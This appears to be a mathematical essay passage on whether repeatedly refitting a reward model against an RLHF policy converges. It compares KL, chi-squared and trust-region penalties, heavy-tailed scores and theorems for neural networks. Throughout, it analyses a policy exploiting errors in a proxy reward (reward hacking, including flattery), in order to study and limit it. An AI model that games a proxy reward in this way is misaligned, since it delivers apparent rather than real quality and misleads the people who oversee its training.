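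If an exploit has starting probability 0.001 and outscores every ordinary answer, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent at n = 10 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. If all ordinary answers have the same score and the exploit falls just below it, best-of-n returns the exploit only when all n samples are exploits, which almost never happens. An arbitrarily small change in score can therefore move the exploit's share by about 1 percentage point at n = 10 and 63 points at n = 1,000. The share jumps at any n above 1 because best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores, and n determines the size of the jump. Choosing among the n samples with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ) removes the jump.

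Variation among the ordinary answers also removes the jump, though the response still steepens as n grows. Suppose a refit lowers the exploit's score until one ordinary answer in a thousand beats it. The exploit's share barely changes at n = 10, from 1.00 to 0.99 per cent, but it drops from 63 to 23 per cent at n = 1,000, because a search that large usually finds one of the better ordinary answers.

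### High sensitivity only near ties

Most changes in the target barely change a strong optimizer's output. For two answers that start out equally likely, the slope p(1 − p)/τ depends on the temperature τ as follows:

| Temperature τ | Slope at a tie | Slope at a lead of 0.1 | Width of the band of leads where the slope exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.41 |
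| 0.01 | 25 | 0.0045 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 250 | practically 0 | 0.014 |

At a lead of 0.1, the policy with τ = 0.01 is about 55 times *less* sensitive than the one with τ = 1, because it already gives the leading answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. As the lead goes from very negative to very positive, p rises from 0 to 1, so the area under the slope curve is always 1 and a higher peak has to be narrower.

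ε is a worst case over all pairs of proxies, so a loop that stays away from ties could converge easily even though its ε is very large.

The same area argument extends the previous section's result about variety among prompts to every temperature. In the flattery example, suppose the density of the margin m across prompts is at most b. The slope of the exploit's overall share is the average of the individual curves over m. Each curve has area 1, so this average cannot exceed b at any temperature. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit is 1, even for a perfect optimizer. If they are spread evenly over a band of width 0.01, the limit is 100, and lowering the temperature can raise the sensitivity toward 100.

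### Whether refitting leads to ties

The narrowness of the band would matter little if refitting drove the loop into it, which it plausibly could. Correct labels lower an exploit's score only while the policy uses that exploit, so the correction stops when another answer's score matches it.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which two actions have exactly the same reward under the only stable policy. The more often a policy plays the first action, the lower that action's reward and the higher the second's. The second action has the higher reward whenever the policy plays the first at all, so the stable policy never plays the first. The paper does not present such ties as a general tendency of refitting. The next example, a new derivation rather than a published result, tests the idea for a refitted proxy.

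Let θ be the exploit's lead in score over an ordinary answer, and suppose the exploit is truly worse by 1, so the correct lead is −1. With no data on the exploit, the proxy generalizes wrongly from other answers and gives it a lead of +1. Let p be the exploit's share of the latest answers. The refit minimizes

½p(θ + 1)² + ¼(θ − 1)²,

where the first term is the error on the exploits in the data and the second pulls θ towards the mistaken default. The solution is θ = (0.5 − p)/(0.5 + p). This equals 1 if the policy never used the exploit, 0 if it used it half the time, and −⅓ if it always did.

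If the two answers start out equally likely, the only stable point is θ = 0, an exact tie, at every temperature. Near the tie, p rises by 1/(4τ) per unit of θ, and the next θ falls by 1 per unit of p. Each round therefore multiplies a small error by −1/(4τ), and refitting converges only if τ is at least 0.25. At τ = 0.5, starting from θ = 1, the next four fits are −0.28, 0.16, −0.07 and 0.04. At τ = 0.01, the fits alternate between 1 and −0.33, and the policy switches between always using the exploit and never using it. Even when refitting converges, the policy still uses the exploit in half its answers.

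In this example, the stable point of refitting is where a strong optimizer is most sensitive, but the loop need not spend any time there. In the cycle at τ = 0.01, θ moves by 1.33 while the exploit's share moves by 1, so the average slope is 0.75, compared with 25 at the tie. Each refit jumps over the steep part of the curve, and that part matters only because it prevents the loop from settling.

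The result also depends on earlier comparisons losing weight when the proxy is refit. If the developer keeps the first round's comparisons at full weight, θ stays at about −0.33 after the first correction. At τ = 0.01 the policy then practically never returns to the exploit, and small changes in θ have almost no effect on the policy. If instead the pull towards the mistaken default is four times as strong, even a policy that always uses the exploit lowers θ only to ⅓, so at low temperature the loop settles on the exploit, again far from a tie.

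When there are many exploits, correcting the score of one moves the policy to the next highest-scoring one, and each switch passes through a point where the two scores are equal. If corrected scores stay low, the policy doesn't return to those exploits, and a finite list eventually runs out. If the scores rise again after the policy moves on, it can return to the same exploits indefinitely.

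## Penalties and trust regions that cap the response

In RLHF, the developer sets τ, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A higher τ lowers the steepest slope of the policy's response, so in principle some τ is high enough to guarantee that refitting converges. Calculating that value requires constants that are hard to measure, and a high τ also limits what the policy can learn.

### From a change in scores to a change in behaviour

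Suppose that refitting changes every answer's score by at most η. Under the exponential response formula, the odds between any two answers then change by a factor of at most K = exp(2η/τ), because one score can rise by η while the other falls by η. The same limit holds for the odds between any two groups of answers. When the odds of an event rise by a factor K, its probability changes most if it goes from 1/(1 + √K) to √K/(1 + √K). The difference is (√K − 1)/(√K + 1), which equals tanh(η/(2τ)), so

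TV(π, π′) ≤ tanh(η/(2τ)).

This is a special case of a sharp bound for probability distributions in general, which Cohen and Fausti (2023) prove in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. The bound is reached when there are two equally likely answers and the one that trailed by η comes to lead by η. With η = 0.01, the policy can move at most 0.5 per cent of its probability at τ = 1 and at most 46 per cent at τ = 0.01.

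The convergence theorem needs a bound per unit change in the reward model's parameters. Let κ be the most that any answer's score can change per unit change in θ, so that the gap between two scores changes by at most 2κ. With data points at most R apart, the previous section's threshold then becomes

τ > κRβ/(2γ).

Because tanh levels off, falling slightly short of this threshold does limited harm. Two proxies at distance d differ by at most κd in any score, so their refits are at most (βR/γ) tanh(κd/(2τ)) apart. Applying this bound to successive rounds shows that if τ is 1 per cent below the threshold, the loop may cycle forever, but successive policies eventually differ by at most about 17 per cent of their probability. The bound rises to about 53 per cent when τ is 10 per cent below the threshold, and to about 96 per cent when τ is half the threshold.

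The missing number is κ, which is the length of the longest feature vector when the reward model is linear in fixed features. A neural network has no such simple constant. In a chain of 50 weights that multiply an input of 1 in turn, a small change in one weight changes the output by the size of that change times the product of the other 49 weights. That product is about 107 if they all equal 1.1 and 0.006 if they all equal 0.9. The theorems of Xu and of Cohen and Fausti don't deal with a reward model's parameters, so they don't help here.

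A developer can compare two reward models on a sample of answers and measure how much the scores changed. But η is a maximum over all possible answers, and the answer whose score changed most may be an exploit that the sample doesn't contain. The developer can therefore tell from the formula which direction to adjust τ, but not by how much.

### Fixed references, entropy bonuses and trust regions

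The bound applies in full when every round uses the same reference policy and the same coefficient. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) sets up the penalty this way and treats KL as infinite if the policy takes an action that the reference never takes, so such actions stay at zero probability whatever their score. For multi-step tasks, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the optimal policy has the same exponential form, with long-run action values in place of scores. Small changes in reward add up over a task's H steps, as in the previous section, so the bound at the first step weakens to tanh(Hη/(2τ)).

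An entropy bonus in effect replaces the reference policy with a uniform one. The tanh bound stays the same, because the reference cancels out of the comparison between odds before and after a refit, but the resulting language model is different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e¹⁰⁸² possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If all the others have equal scores, one answer needs a lead of 1,082τ to take half the probability. Xu notes that the bonus adds stability but makes behaviour more random, and for text that is a serious drawback. A KL penalty instead pulls the policy towards the fluent text of the starting model.

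A trust region limits how far each update may move from the current policy, which slows the response to the scores but doesn't cap it. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) uses a penalty of this kind. Let a be the penalty's coefficient and Δ the difference between two answers' scores. If the scores stay fixed, an ideal update multiplies the odds between the answers by exp(Δ/a), and n updates multiply them by exp(nΔ/a), the same result as a fixed reference with temperature a/n. With a = 1 and Δ = 0.1, two equally likely answers move to 52.5 per cent and 47.5 per cent after one update, but after a hundred the higher-scoring answer has over 99.99 per cent.

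If the reward model changes and the developer keeps training the same policy, the exponents from all the reward models add up. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) describes the corresponding effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, where repeated KL regularization averages past value estimates.

A fixed penalty coefficient limits how sharply the policy responds to a change in reward, but training practice can also remove that limit while keeping the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust the coefficient during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which limits only the size of a jump. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and the target is 0.1. The policy then gives 72 per cent to whichever answer scores higher, however small the lead, so a tiny change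 that reverses the order shifts each answer's probability by 44 percentage points.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the KL penalty the industry standard in RLHF. Some training recipes drop it, which leaves no fixed τ. In the idealized calculation above, the effective temperature is then a/n, so how sharply the policy responds depends on the length of training.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the KL penalty helps when the proxy is fixed. They trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without the penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, whereas with the best KL coefficient it rose to 16.81. They did not refit the proxy, so the experiment tests the penalty's effect on overoptimization but not on convergence.

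### How much regularization a convergence proof requires

In performative reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly re-optimizes its policy, and the environment's rewards and transitions respond to the policy it deploys. Mandal and colleagues prove that this retraining loop converges with enough regularization. The learner subtracts (λ/2)‖d‖² from its objective, where d, the *occupancy measure*, lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This penalty adds curvature to the learner's objective, so λ plays the role of γ in the original theorem.

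Let S be the number of states, g the discount factor, and εᵣ and εₚ the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. Retraining converges if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − g)⁴.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, restate the requirement as order S^(5/2)ε/(1 − g)⁴, leaving out the constants. With 10 states and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 3 million times ε. The original formula, which includes the constants, gives about 200 million times ε when εᵣ = εₚ = ε.

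A policy under such a penalty can learn almost nothing. When ε = 0.01, λ is about 2 million. In a state with a total occupancy of 1 and two actions that lead to the same place but differ in reward by 1, the optimal policy chooses the better action with probability ½ + 1/(2λ), or 50.000025 per cent. That probability reaches 60 per cent only if λ is 5 or less, which the theorem allows only when ε is below about 0.000000025.

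Mandal and colleagues also bound the gap in reward between the stable policy and the best policy for the environment the stable policy produces. Ignoring constants, their bound for this example is about 350 million times ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is tiny.

Far weaker penalties than the theorem requires were enough in simulation. Mandal and colleagues had one agent steer an actor across a grid while other agents, choosing by a softmax rule, could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly but failed to converge when their softmax temperature was 0.005. Even in a ten-state world, the theorem would cover λ = 1 only for ε below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Rank and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in a similar grid.

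Much of the gap comes from letting the transitions respond. Refitting a reward model changes the rewards but not what happens when a language model adds a word to its answer. A much weaker condition is enough in that case, though this result is not one of the paper's theorems. With fixed transitions, the possible occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, and the learner's optimum is the point in that set closest to r/λ, where r lists the rewards. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. One round therefore multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most εᵣ/λ, so any λ above εᵣ ensures convergence, for any number of states and any discount factor. In the ten-state example, the published formula with εₚ set to 0 would require 7.6 million times εᵣ.

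Meeting the smaller requirement can still make the policy worse, because εᵣ, which now measures how far a refit moves the rewards when the policy changes, can be large. In the previous section's example with one exploit, the exploit's refitted lead falls by up to 4 per unit of its share, which makes εᵣ about 2.8. With λ at that level, the policy would use the exploit in about a third of its answers even if the proxy scored it correctly, one point below the ordinary answer.

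Raising λ doesn't always help under an entropy bonus. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a condition under which every stationary point of a policy's performance in its own environment is performatively optimal, not merely stable. The condition requires the regularizer to outweigh the environment's shift, but part of the formula's term for that shift also grows with λ. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, no λ satisfies the condition once εₚ exceeds about two in a million.

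### Stable points that regularization removes

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding curvature to force ρ below 1 "can be destructive, potentially eliminating the meaningful equilibria". One reason is that there is exactly one stable point when ρ is below 1, so a loop that has several must lose the rest.

Suppose the loss is ½(z − θ)² and the response is z = 3 tanh θ, so ε and ρ are both 3. The stable points are 0 and about ±2.98, and refitting converges to one of the outer two from any start except 0. Adding a penalty of λθ²/2 to the loss lowers ρ to 3/(1 + λ), so the guarantee requires λ above 2, which leaves 0 as the only stable point. Refitting would have converged without the penalty, and a penalty large enough for the guarantee removes both outer stable points.

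The penalty does less damage when the loop has one stable point and overshoots it. In the earlier example with response 1 − 1.5θ, λ = 0.6 is enough to stop the swings from growing, and it moves the stable point only from 0.4 to 0.32. Loops with a single exploit are closer to this case, because a higher score for the exploit produces correct labels that lower its score at the next refit.

### Exploits that cost almost no KL

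A KL penalty can also fail to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate, which was its original purpose. This can happen when scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any such distribution of scores under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, true quality may not improve at all.

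For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is t⁻³ for t above 1. A score above 10,000 then has probability 10⁻¹², and such scores average 15,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003.

If scores have a heavy tail, the normalizing constant Z is infinite at every τ, so the exponential response formula defines no policy and the tanh bound does not apply. If scores have an upper limit, Z is finite and the bound holds again, but it limits only how fast the policy changes, and a policy that changes smoothly can still exploit the proxy. Refitting would also be slow to correct such exploits, because a developer who labels 10,000 answers would see the once-in-a-thousand exploit only about ten times.

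Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They sampled 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 answers from a chat model, then searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best input they found in 1 per cent of its answers would have raised its average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence. They caution that a stronger search might find inputs with more extreme scores, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Clipping the scores removes the problem unless the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits.

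Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The independence assumption is doubtful. In their counterexample, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors occur only among answers of middling quality, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in quality.

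### Penalizing rare behaviour and visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. It penalizes behaviour that was rare under the starting policy much more heavily than KL does. The once-in-a-thousand exploit above has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A policy's gain in average score is at most the standard deviation of the starting scores times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the gain even when the starting scores are heavy-tailed, provided their variance is finite.

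The choice also changes how sharply the policy responds. Consider a penalty of c/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is simpler than the square-root version that Laidlaw and colleagues use. As long as no answer's probability reaches zero, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π₀(y)(1 + (r(y) − r̄)/c),

where r̄ is the average score under π₀. An exploit that starts at one in a million needs a lead of about 500,000c to reach half the answers, compared with 13.8τ under a KL penalty. Its share rises by only about one millionth per unit of lead, divided by c. Rarity, which barely slows an exploit under KL, is strong protection here. The same protection keeps out an excellent answer that the starting model rarely gives.

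Their Theorem 5.1 relates the penalty to true quality. If proxy and true reward have correlation q on the starting policy's behaviour, then, measuring both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − q²)χ²))/q.

With q = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a true improvement. Refitting could help by raising q, but the theorem requires the correlation to hold on the reference policy's behaviour, not the latest policy's.

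They also argue for penalizing changes in the states a policy visits, not just in its actions. An agent that takes an irreversible action with 1 per cent probability at each step behaves almost the same at each step as one that never takes it, but after 100 steps the chance that it has done so is 63 per cent. A cap on the change in each action therefore still allows a large shift in the data.

In a simulation of insulin dosing, the best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the starting policy's −72.6. The best chi-squared penalty on states and actions together reached −47.6. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing states and actions together. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 in that setting and KL scored 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between KL training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues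 expect the two approaches to diverge once developers train language models over many turns or with tools.

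## Convergence for neural networks and the choice of distance

The guarantees so far assume that the loss is strongly convex in the proxy's parameters, which is not true for neural networks. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. The loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is ½ at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Adding a quadratic penalty makes a convex loss strongly convex, but it does not help here. The penalty λ(a² + b²)/2 makes the loss convex near a = b = 0 only if λ is at least 1, and then the penalized loss is smallest at a = b = 0, where the network always outputs zero.

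Several papers avoid this obstacle by assuming less about the loss. But the best-known of these results assume more about the response, and a capable optimizer is unlikely to satisfy the added assumptions.

### Comparing proxies by their predictions

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) start from the fact that most losses are convex in a network's prediction, though not in its weights. Squared error, ½(f(x) − y)² for a prediction f(x) and a label y, has curvature 1 in f(x) everywhere. They therefore measure the distance between two proxies by how much their predictions differ, so the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) above count as the same proxy. This distance suits an optimizer that responds to scores and has no access to the weights. It also removes the need for the previous section's constant κ, which has no simple value for a deep network.

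Sensitivity then needs a new definition. Let ‖f − f′‖² be the average squared difference between the predictions of two proxies, f and f′. The response map is ε-sensitive in the new sense if, for every pair,

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The chi-squared divergence on the left is the average of (r − 1)² over data from D(f), where r is a data point's probability under D(f′) divided by its probability under D(f). Both sides are squared, so √ε now replaces the earlier ε.

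Mofakhami and colleagues average the difference in predictions over the *base distribution*, the data as they were before anyone deployed a proxy. Their contraction ratio is √(Cε)M/γ, where M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction, γ is its least curvature in the prediction, and C limits how thinly any response may cover the base data. Khorsandi and colleagues instead average over D(f), the data that the current proxy provokes, and C drops out. Their Theorem 1 says that two refits, u from the data of f and u′ from the data of f′, satisfy

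‖u − u′‖ ≤ (√ε M/γ)‖f − f′‖.

If √ε M/γ is below 1, refitting on the newest data converges to a single stable set of predictions.

This follows from how the loss changes as we move a little way from u′ towards u. The loss cannot fall on data from D(f′), because u′ is the best fit there, but on data from D(f), where u is the best fit, curvature makes it fall at a rate of at least γ‖u − u′‖². These rates differ only because the probabilities of the data points differ, and each point contributes at most M times the gap between u and u′ there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between the rates is at most M‖u − u′‖√χ². Dividing by γ‖u − u′‖ gives ‖u − u′‖ ≤ (M/γ)√χ², and the sensitivity condition then gives the theorem. The bound uses M instead of β because chi-squared compares the probabilities of data points, not how far they move. The slope of the loss can therefore change abruptly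 from one data point to the next, as long as it stays bounded.

The argument works only if every proxy between u′ and u is available, so the class of prediction functions must be convex. Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks may require a network twice as large. Mofakhami and colleagues give a second result for this case, limited to squared error. If a network can always approximate the ideal prediction to within a small error, and 2√(Cε)M/γ is below 1, refitting reaches a neighbourhood of stability whose size shrinks as that error does.

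### How sharp the threshold is

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, meant to show that no better general rate is possible under these assumptions. Their example uses normal distributions, but with an incorrect formula for the chi-squared divergence between them. The correct value for two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means m apart is exp(m²/σ²) − 1. The example therefore shows only that the threshold is right up to a constant factor.

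An example with a two-valued outcome shows that refitting can fail to converge when the contraction ratio is only slightly above 1. Suppose every proxy predicts a single number θ between −0.01 and 0.01, the outcome y is +1 or −1 with mean kθ, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Each refit replaces θ with kθ, or with the nearest permitted value if kθ is out of range. Here γ is 1, M is 1.01 and √ε is within 0.01% of |k|, so the contraction ratio is about 1.01|k|. At k = −0.98 the ratio is 0.99 and refitting converges to 0. At k = −1.02 the ratio is 1.03 and refitting ends up alternating between −0.01 and 0.01.

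The sign of k affects whether refitting settles. At k = 1.02, the fits drift to the edge of the range, which is itself a stable point, and stay there. The published example behaves the same way above the threshold, so it shows only that refitting can miss one particular stable point. In the coin example with negative k, refitting can fail to settle at all.

### Which losses and which optimizers qualify

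Squared error qualifies whenever predictions and labels are bounded. If both lie between 0 and 1, then M and γ are 1 and the condition is ε < 1. Mofakhami and colleagues note that M is finite for any continuously differentiable loss on bounded predictions, so curvature is the harder requirement to meet. Absolute error and hinge loss don't meet it because they are piecewise linear.

The usual loss for reward models, log(1 + exp(−s)), falls in between. Here s is the score of the answer that the human preferred minus the score of the other answer. The slope of this loss never exceeds 1, but its curvature shrinks toward 0 as s moves away from 0. If the designer keeps s between −S and S, M/γ is 1 + exp(S), which is 3.7 for S = 1 and 149 for S = 5. At s = 5, the model predicts the human's choice with 99.3 per cent confidence. A reward model allowed to be that confident meets the condition only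 if √ε is below 0.0067, and one with no limit on its confidence never meets it.

Even with squared error, the theorem allows only weak optimization. Suppose two proxies agree except on one answer, which scores 0 under f and 1 under f′, and this change makes the answer m times as frequent. If its frequency under f is p, then ‖f − f′‖² equals p, and χ² is at least p(m − 1)². So √ε is at least m − 1, and the theorem applies only if m is below 2. This excludes any policy that doubles an answer's frequency when its score rises from the bottom of the scale to the top, and useful training changes frequencies by far more than that. Under the exponential response formula, a rare answer becomes about exp(1/τ) times as frequent, so τ must exceed 1.44. A similar calculation shows that any τ above 2.08 is enough.

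Yet with correct labels, refitting a flexible enough reward model would converge even where the theorem does not apply. Under squared error, the best prediction for an answer is the average label that humans give it, which does not depend on which policy wrote the answer. If the data are unlimited and include every answer, a network that can represent these averages learns them in one round and keeps them, however sharply the policy responds. In strategic classification, by contrast, people change their features without changing their qualifications, so an exam mark becomes weaker evidence of qualification as more candidates game the exam.

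If repeated refitting of a reward model fails to converge, the cause must therefore be limited capacity or limited data. Where the data contain no examples, the score depends on how the network generalizes, which caused the cycle in the earlier example with one exploit.

### Gradient steps instead of exact refits

The results above also assume that each refit finds the best network for the current data, which training does not guarantee. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, analyse a loop closer to practice, without assuming convexity. In this loop, the designer deploys a proxy, draws data from the response to it, takes one small gradient step and deploys the result.

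They aim for a weaker kind of stability. A proxy θ is *stationary* if the average gradient of the loss at θ is zero on the data that arises in response to θ, and approximately stationary if the squared length of that gradient is at most some small δ. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this average gradient the gradient of the performative loss, but Li and Wai's definition holds the data fixed, which leaves out the effect of θ on the response.

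Let g be the exact gradient and s the step size. A small enough step reduces the loss on the old data by at least s‖g‖²/2. It also moves θ by s‖g‖, and the resulting shift in the data can raise the loss by at most Bεs‖g‖. Here B is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data if ε measures sensitivity in Wasserstein distance, or twice the largest possible loss if ε measures it in total variation. The loss therefore falls whenever ‖g‖ exceeds 2Bε. Because the loss has a lower limit, the average of ‖g‖² over many rounds falls to at most 4B²ε², and Li and Wai call this remainder a bias. Gradient noise with standard deviation σ adds about 4Bεσ, which makes the bias proportional to ε rather than ε² when ε is small.

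This theorem holds for any ε, with no threshold like the one at ρ = 1. Li and Wai explain that this is because they require the loss to be bounded, or to change at a limited rate with the data, which the strongly convex losses in earlier examples of divergence need not do. But the guarantee weakens as ε grows. If the loss never exceeds 1 and ε measures total variation, the bound on the typical gradient length with exact gradients is 4ε. For a loss whose gradient is never longer than 1, that bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.25. Here ε is again a shift per unit change in the weights, so applying the theorem to a deep network still requires relating its weights to its scores, which is difficult.

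A gradient can also be small where the fit is poor. The tiny network at the start of this section has a gradient of zero at a = b = 0, where it outputs 0 instead of 1. Gradient steps would leave it there, while a full refit would move it away at once. The bound is also on an average over rounds, so it does not prove that the proxy ever stops changing.

### When an exploit enters empty territory

These theorems use different measures of the shift in behaviour, and the choice of measure matters most when an optimizer finds something new. Suppose a share q of a policy's answers moves a distance d, into a region where the old policy put none. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new behaviour is qd, and the total variation is q. The KL and chi-squared divergences of the new behaviour from the old are both infinite, because they divide by the old probability, which is zero there.

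The KL and chi-squared divergences stay finite in the reverse direction. If the fraction q of answers that moved was a random sample of the old ones, the KL divergence of the old behaviour from the new is −ln(1 − q) and the chi-squared divergence is q/(1 − q), both about 0.01 when q is 0.01. The chi-squared theorems still do not apply, because their sensitivity condition covers every pair of proxies in both orders.

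The following table compares four changes, with distances in arbitrary units and both divergences taken from the old behaviour to the new:

| Change in the policy's answers | Wasserstein | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% move 10 units into an empty region | 0.1 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| 1% move 0.01 units into an empty region | 0.0001 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
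| All answers are identical and move 0.01 units | 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| One answer, 10 units from the rest, goes from one in a million to 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |

Wasserstein distance can be small even when the quality of a policy's outputs changes a lot. Adding the word "not" to a medical instruction reverses its value but barely changes its wording, so a policy that inserted the word everywhere would shift only slightly under any distance based on wording. In the original theorem, each data point includes its label, so changing a label does add to the distance. But the proxy's score may still vary steeply with the wording, and convexity in the prediction does not limit how steeply.

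Mofakhami and colleagues use this to show why they could not keep Wasserstein distance. In their counterexample, the proxies are lines through the origin, f(x) = ax/ε, with a between 1 and 3. Each proxy produces a single data point, at x = εa, and the refit is the line that predicts 3.75 there. The next a is therefore 3.75/a however small ε is, and refitting from a = 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. With ε = 0.001, the data point moves only between 0.0015 and 0.0025, but the line with a = 1.5 predicts 2.25 at the first point and 3.75 at the second.

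Total variation has the opposite fault of ignoring distance. In the exam example with 90 per cent strategic candidates, 18 per cent of all candidates score exactly the pass mark. If the examiner raises the pass mark by 0.001, all of them move off the old mark, nearly all to a mark just above it. The total variation is at least 0.18 however small the increase, so the sensitivity in total variation is infinite. But the Wasserstein sensitivity is at most 0.36, and refitting the pass mark to the average mark converges. Total variation does provide a bound that doesn't require a measure of how similar answers are. If a share q of behaviour changes, the average of any loss between 0 and 1 changes by at most q.

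KL and chi-squared both become infinite if the new policy uses any phrasing that the old policy never used, so they don't distinguish dangerous novelties from harmless ones. Chi-squared is far more sensitive than KL to behaviour that was rare but possible under the old policy, as the last row of the table shows.

The measures form an order. As Li and Wai point out, if no two data points are more than R apart, then

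W₁ ≤ R × TV ≤ (R/2)√χ².

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees that the other two are small, but the reverse does not hold. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, choose Wasserstein distance over KL because it reflects the geometry of the data and allows the data to move to new places. But their convergence proof again assumes a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters. Results based on chi-squared apply to neural networks but do not allow the data to move into new regions. Li and Wai's theorem covers both, as long as the move is gradual, but guarantees only approximate stationarity. None of these papers proves exact convergence for a neural network against an optimizer that enters regions the old data never covered.

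### Two reward models that agree on all the data

Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that a finite chi-squared divergence requires the data distributions produced by deploying different models to have the same support, and they describe this as a trade-off for dropping convexity in the parameters. Their model of strategic behaviour satisfies this requirement because people whom the classifier rejects draw new features at random from the original population, so some features become more or less common but no new ones appear.

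Both papers also assume *norm equivalence*, which says that the distance between two proxies on the base data and their distance on any induced data differ by at most constant factors:

c‖f − f′‖²(induced) ≤ ‖f − f′‖²(base) ≤ C‖f − f′‖²(induced).

Two reward models can give the same score to every answer in the base data and differ by 1 on an exploit that the base data do not contain. Their distance on the base data is then zero. If 1 per cent of a later policy's answers are the exploit, their squared distance on the new data is 0.01. The first inequality then requires 0.01c to be at most 0, which no positive c satisfies. The second inequality fails in the opposite case, when a policy stops producing some of the answers in the base data and the two models differ only on those answers.

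Khorsandi and colleagues use norm equivalence only to prove that a stable point exists, and it does not affect the convergence rate in their theorem. Dropping it would not help, because their sensitivity condition has the same gap. The distance on the right-hand side of that condition is an average over the current data. If those data do not contain the exploit, the two reward models are at distance zero, and the condition requires the policy to respond identically to both. But an optimizer that searches for high scores will respond to the one answer on which they differ, so the condition rules out the discovery of a new exploit.

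A language model gives almost every text some positive probability, so no region is strictly empty and the constants are finite, but they can still be huge. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 1 per cent when its score rises by 1, √ε is at least 9,999. A developer could not easily measure this in advance, because 10,000 answers sampled from the old policy would have a 99 per cent chance of not including that answer.

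### An impossibility result for prediction sets

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study a related problem and give a threshold that could be read as a conclusion about strong feedback. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. The standard method calibrates these sets on past data and assumes that future data follow the same distribution. Mahrous and Di Pietro examine when the sets can be valid on the data that a stable proxy provokes. Their sensitivity L is the largest total variation between two responses per unit of distance between the proxies.

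They prove that when L is 1 or more, no finite-sample procedure can guarantee both the chosen coverage and sets that ever exclude a label, if the guarantee must hold in every environment with a stable point and a sensitivity of at most L.

The proof compares two environments with a yes-or-no outcome. The proxy is a number θ between 0 and 1, and each refit sets it to the observed frequency of "yes". In the first environment the frequency is θ + e, capped at 1 − e. In the second it is θ − e, with a minimum of e. The stable points are 1 − e and e respectively, so when e is small, "yes" is almost certain at the first and almost impossible at the second. Yet for any deployed θ, the two frequencies differ by at most 2e. For any sample size, we can choose e small enough that we can't tell from the sample which environment produced it. The only set that is safe in both environments contains both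 "yes" and "no".

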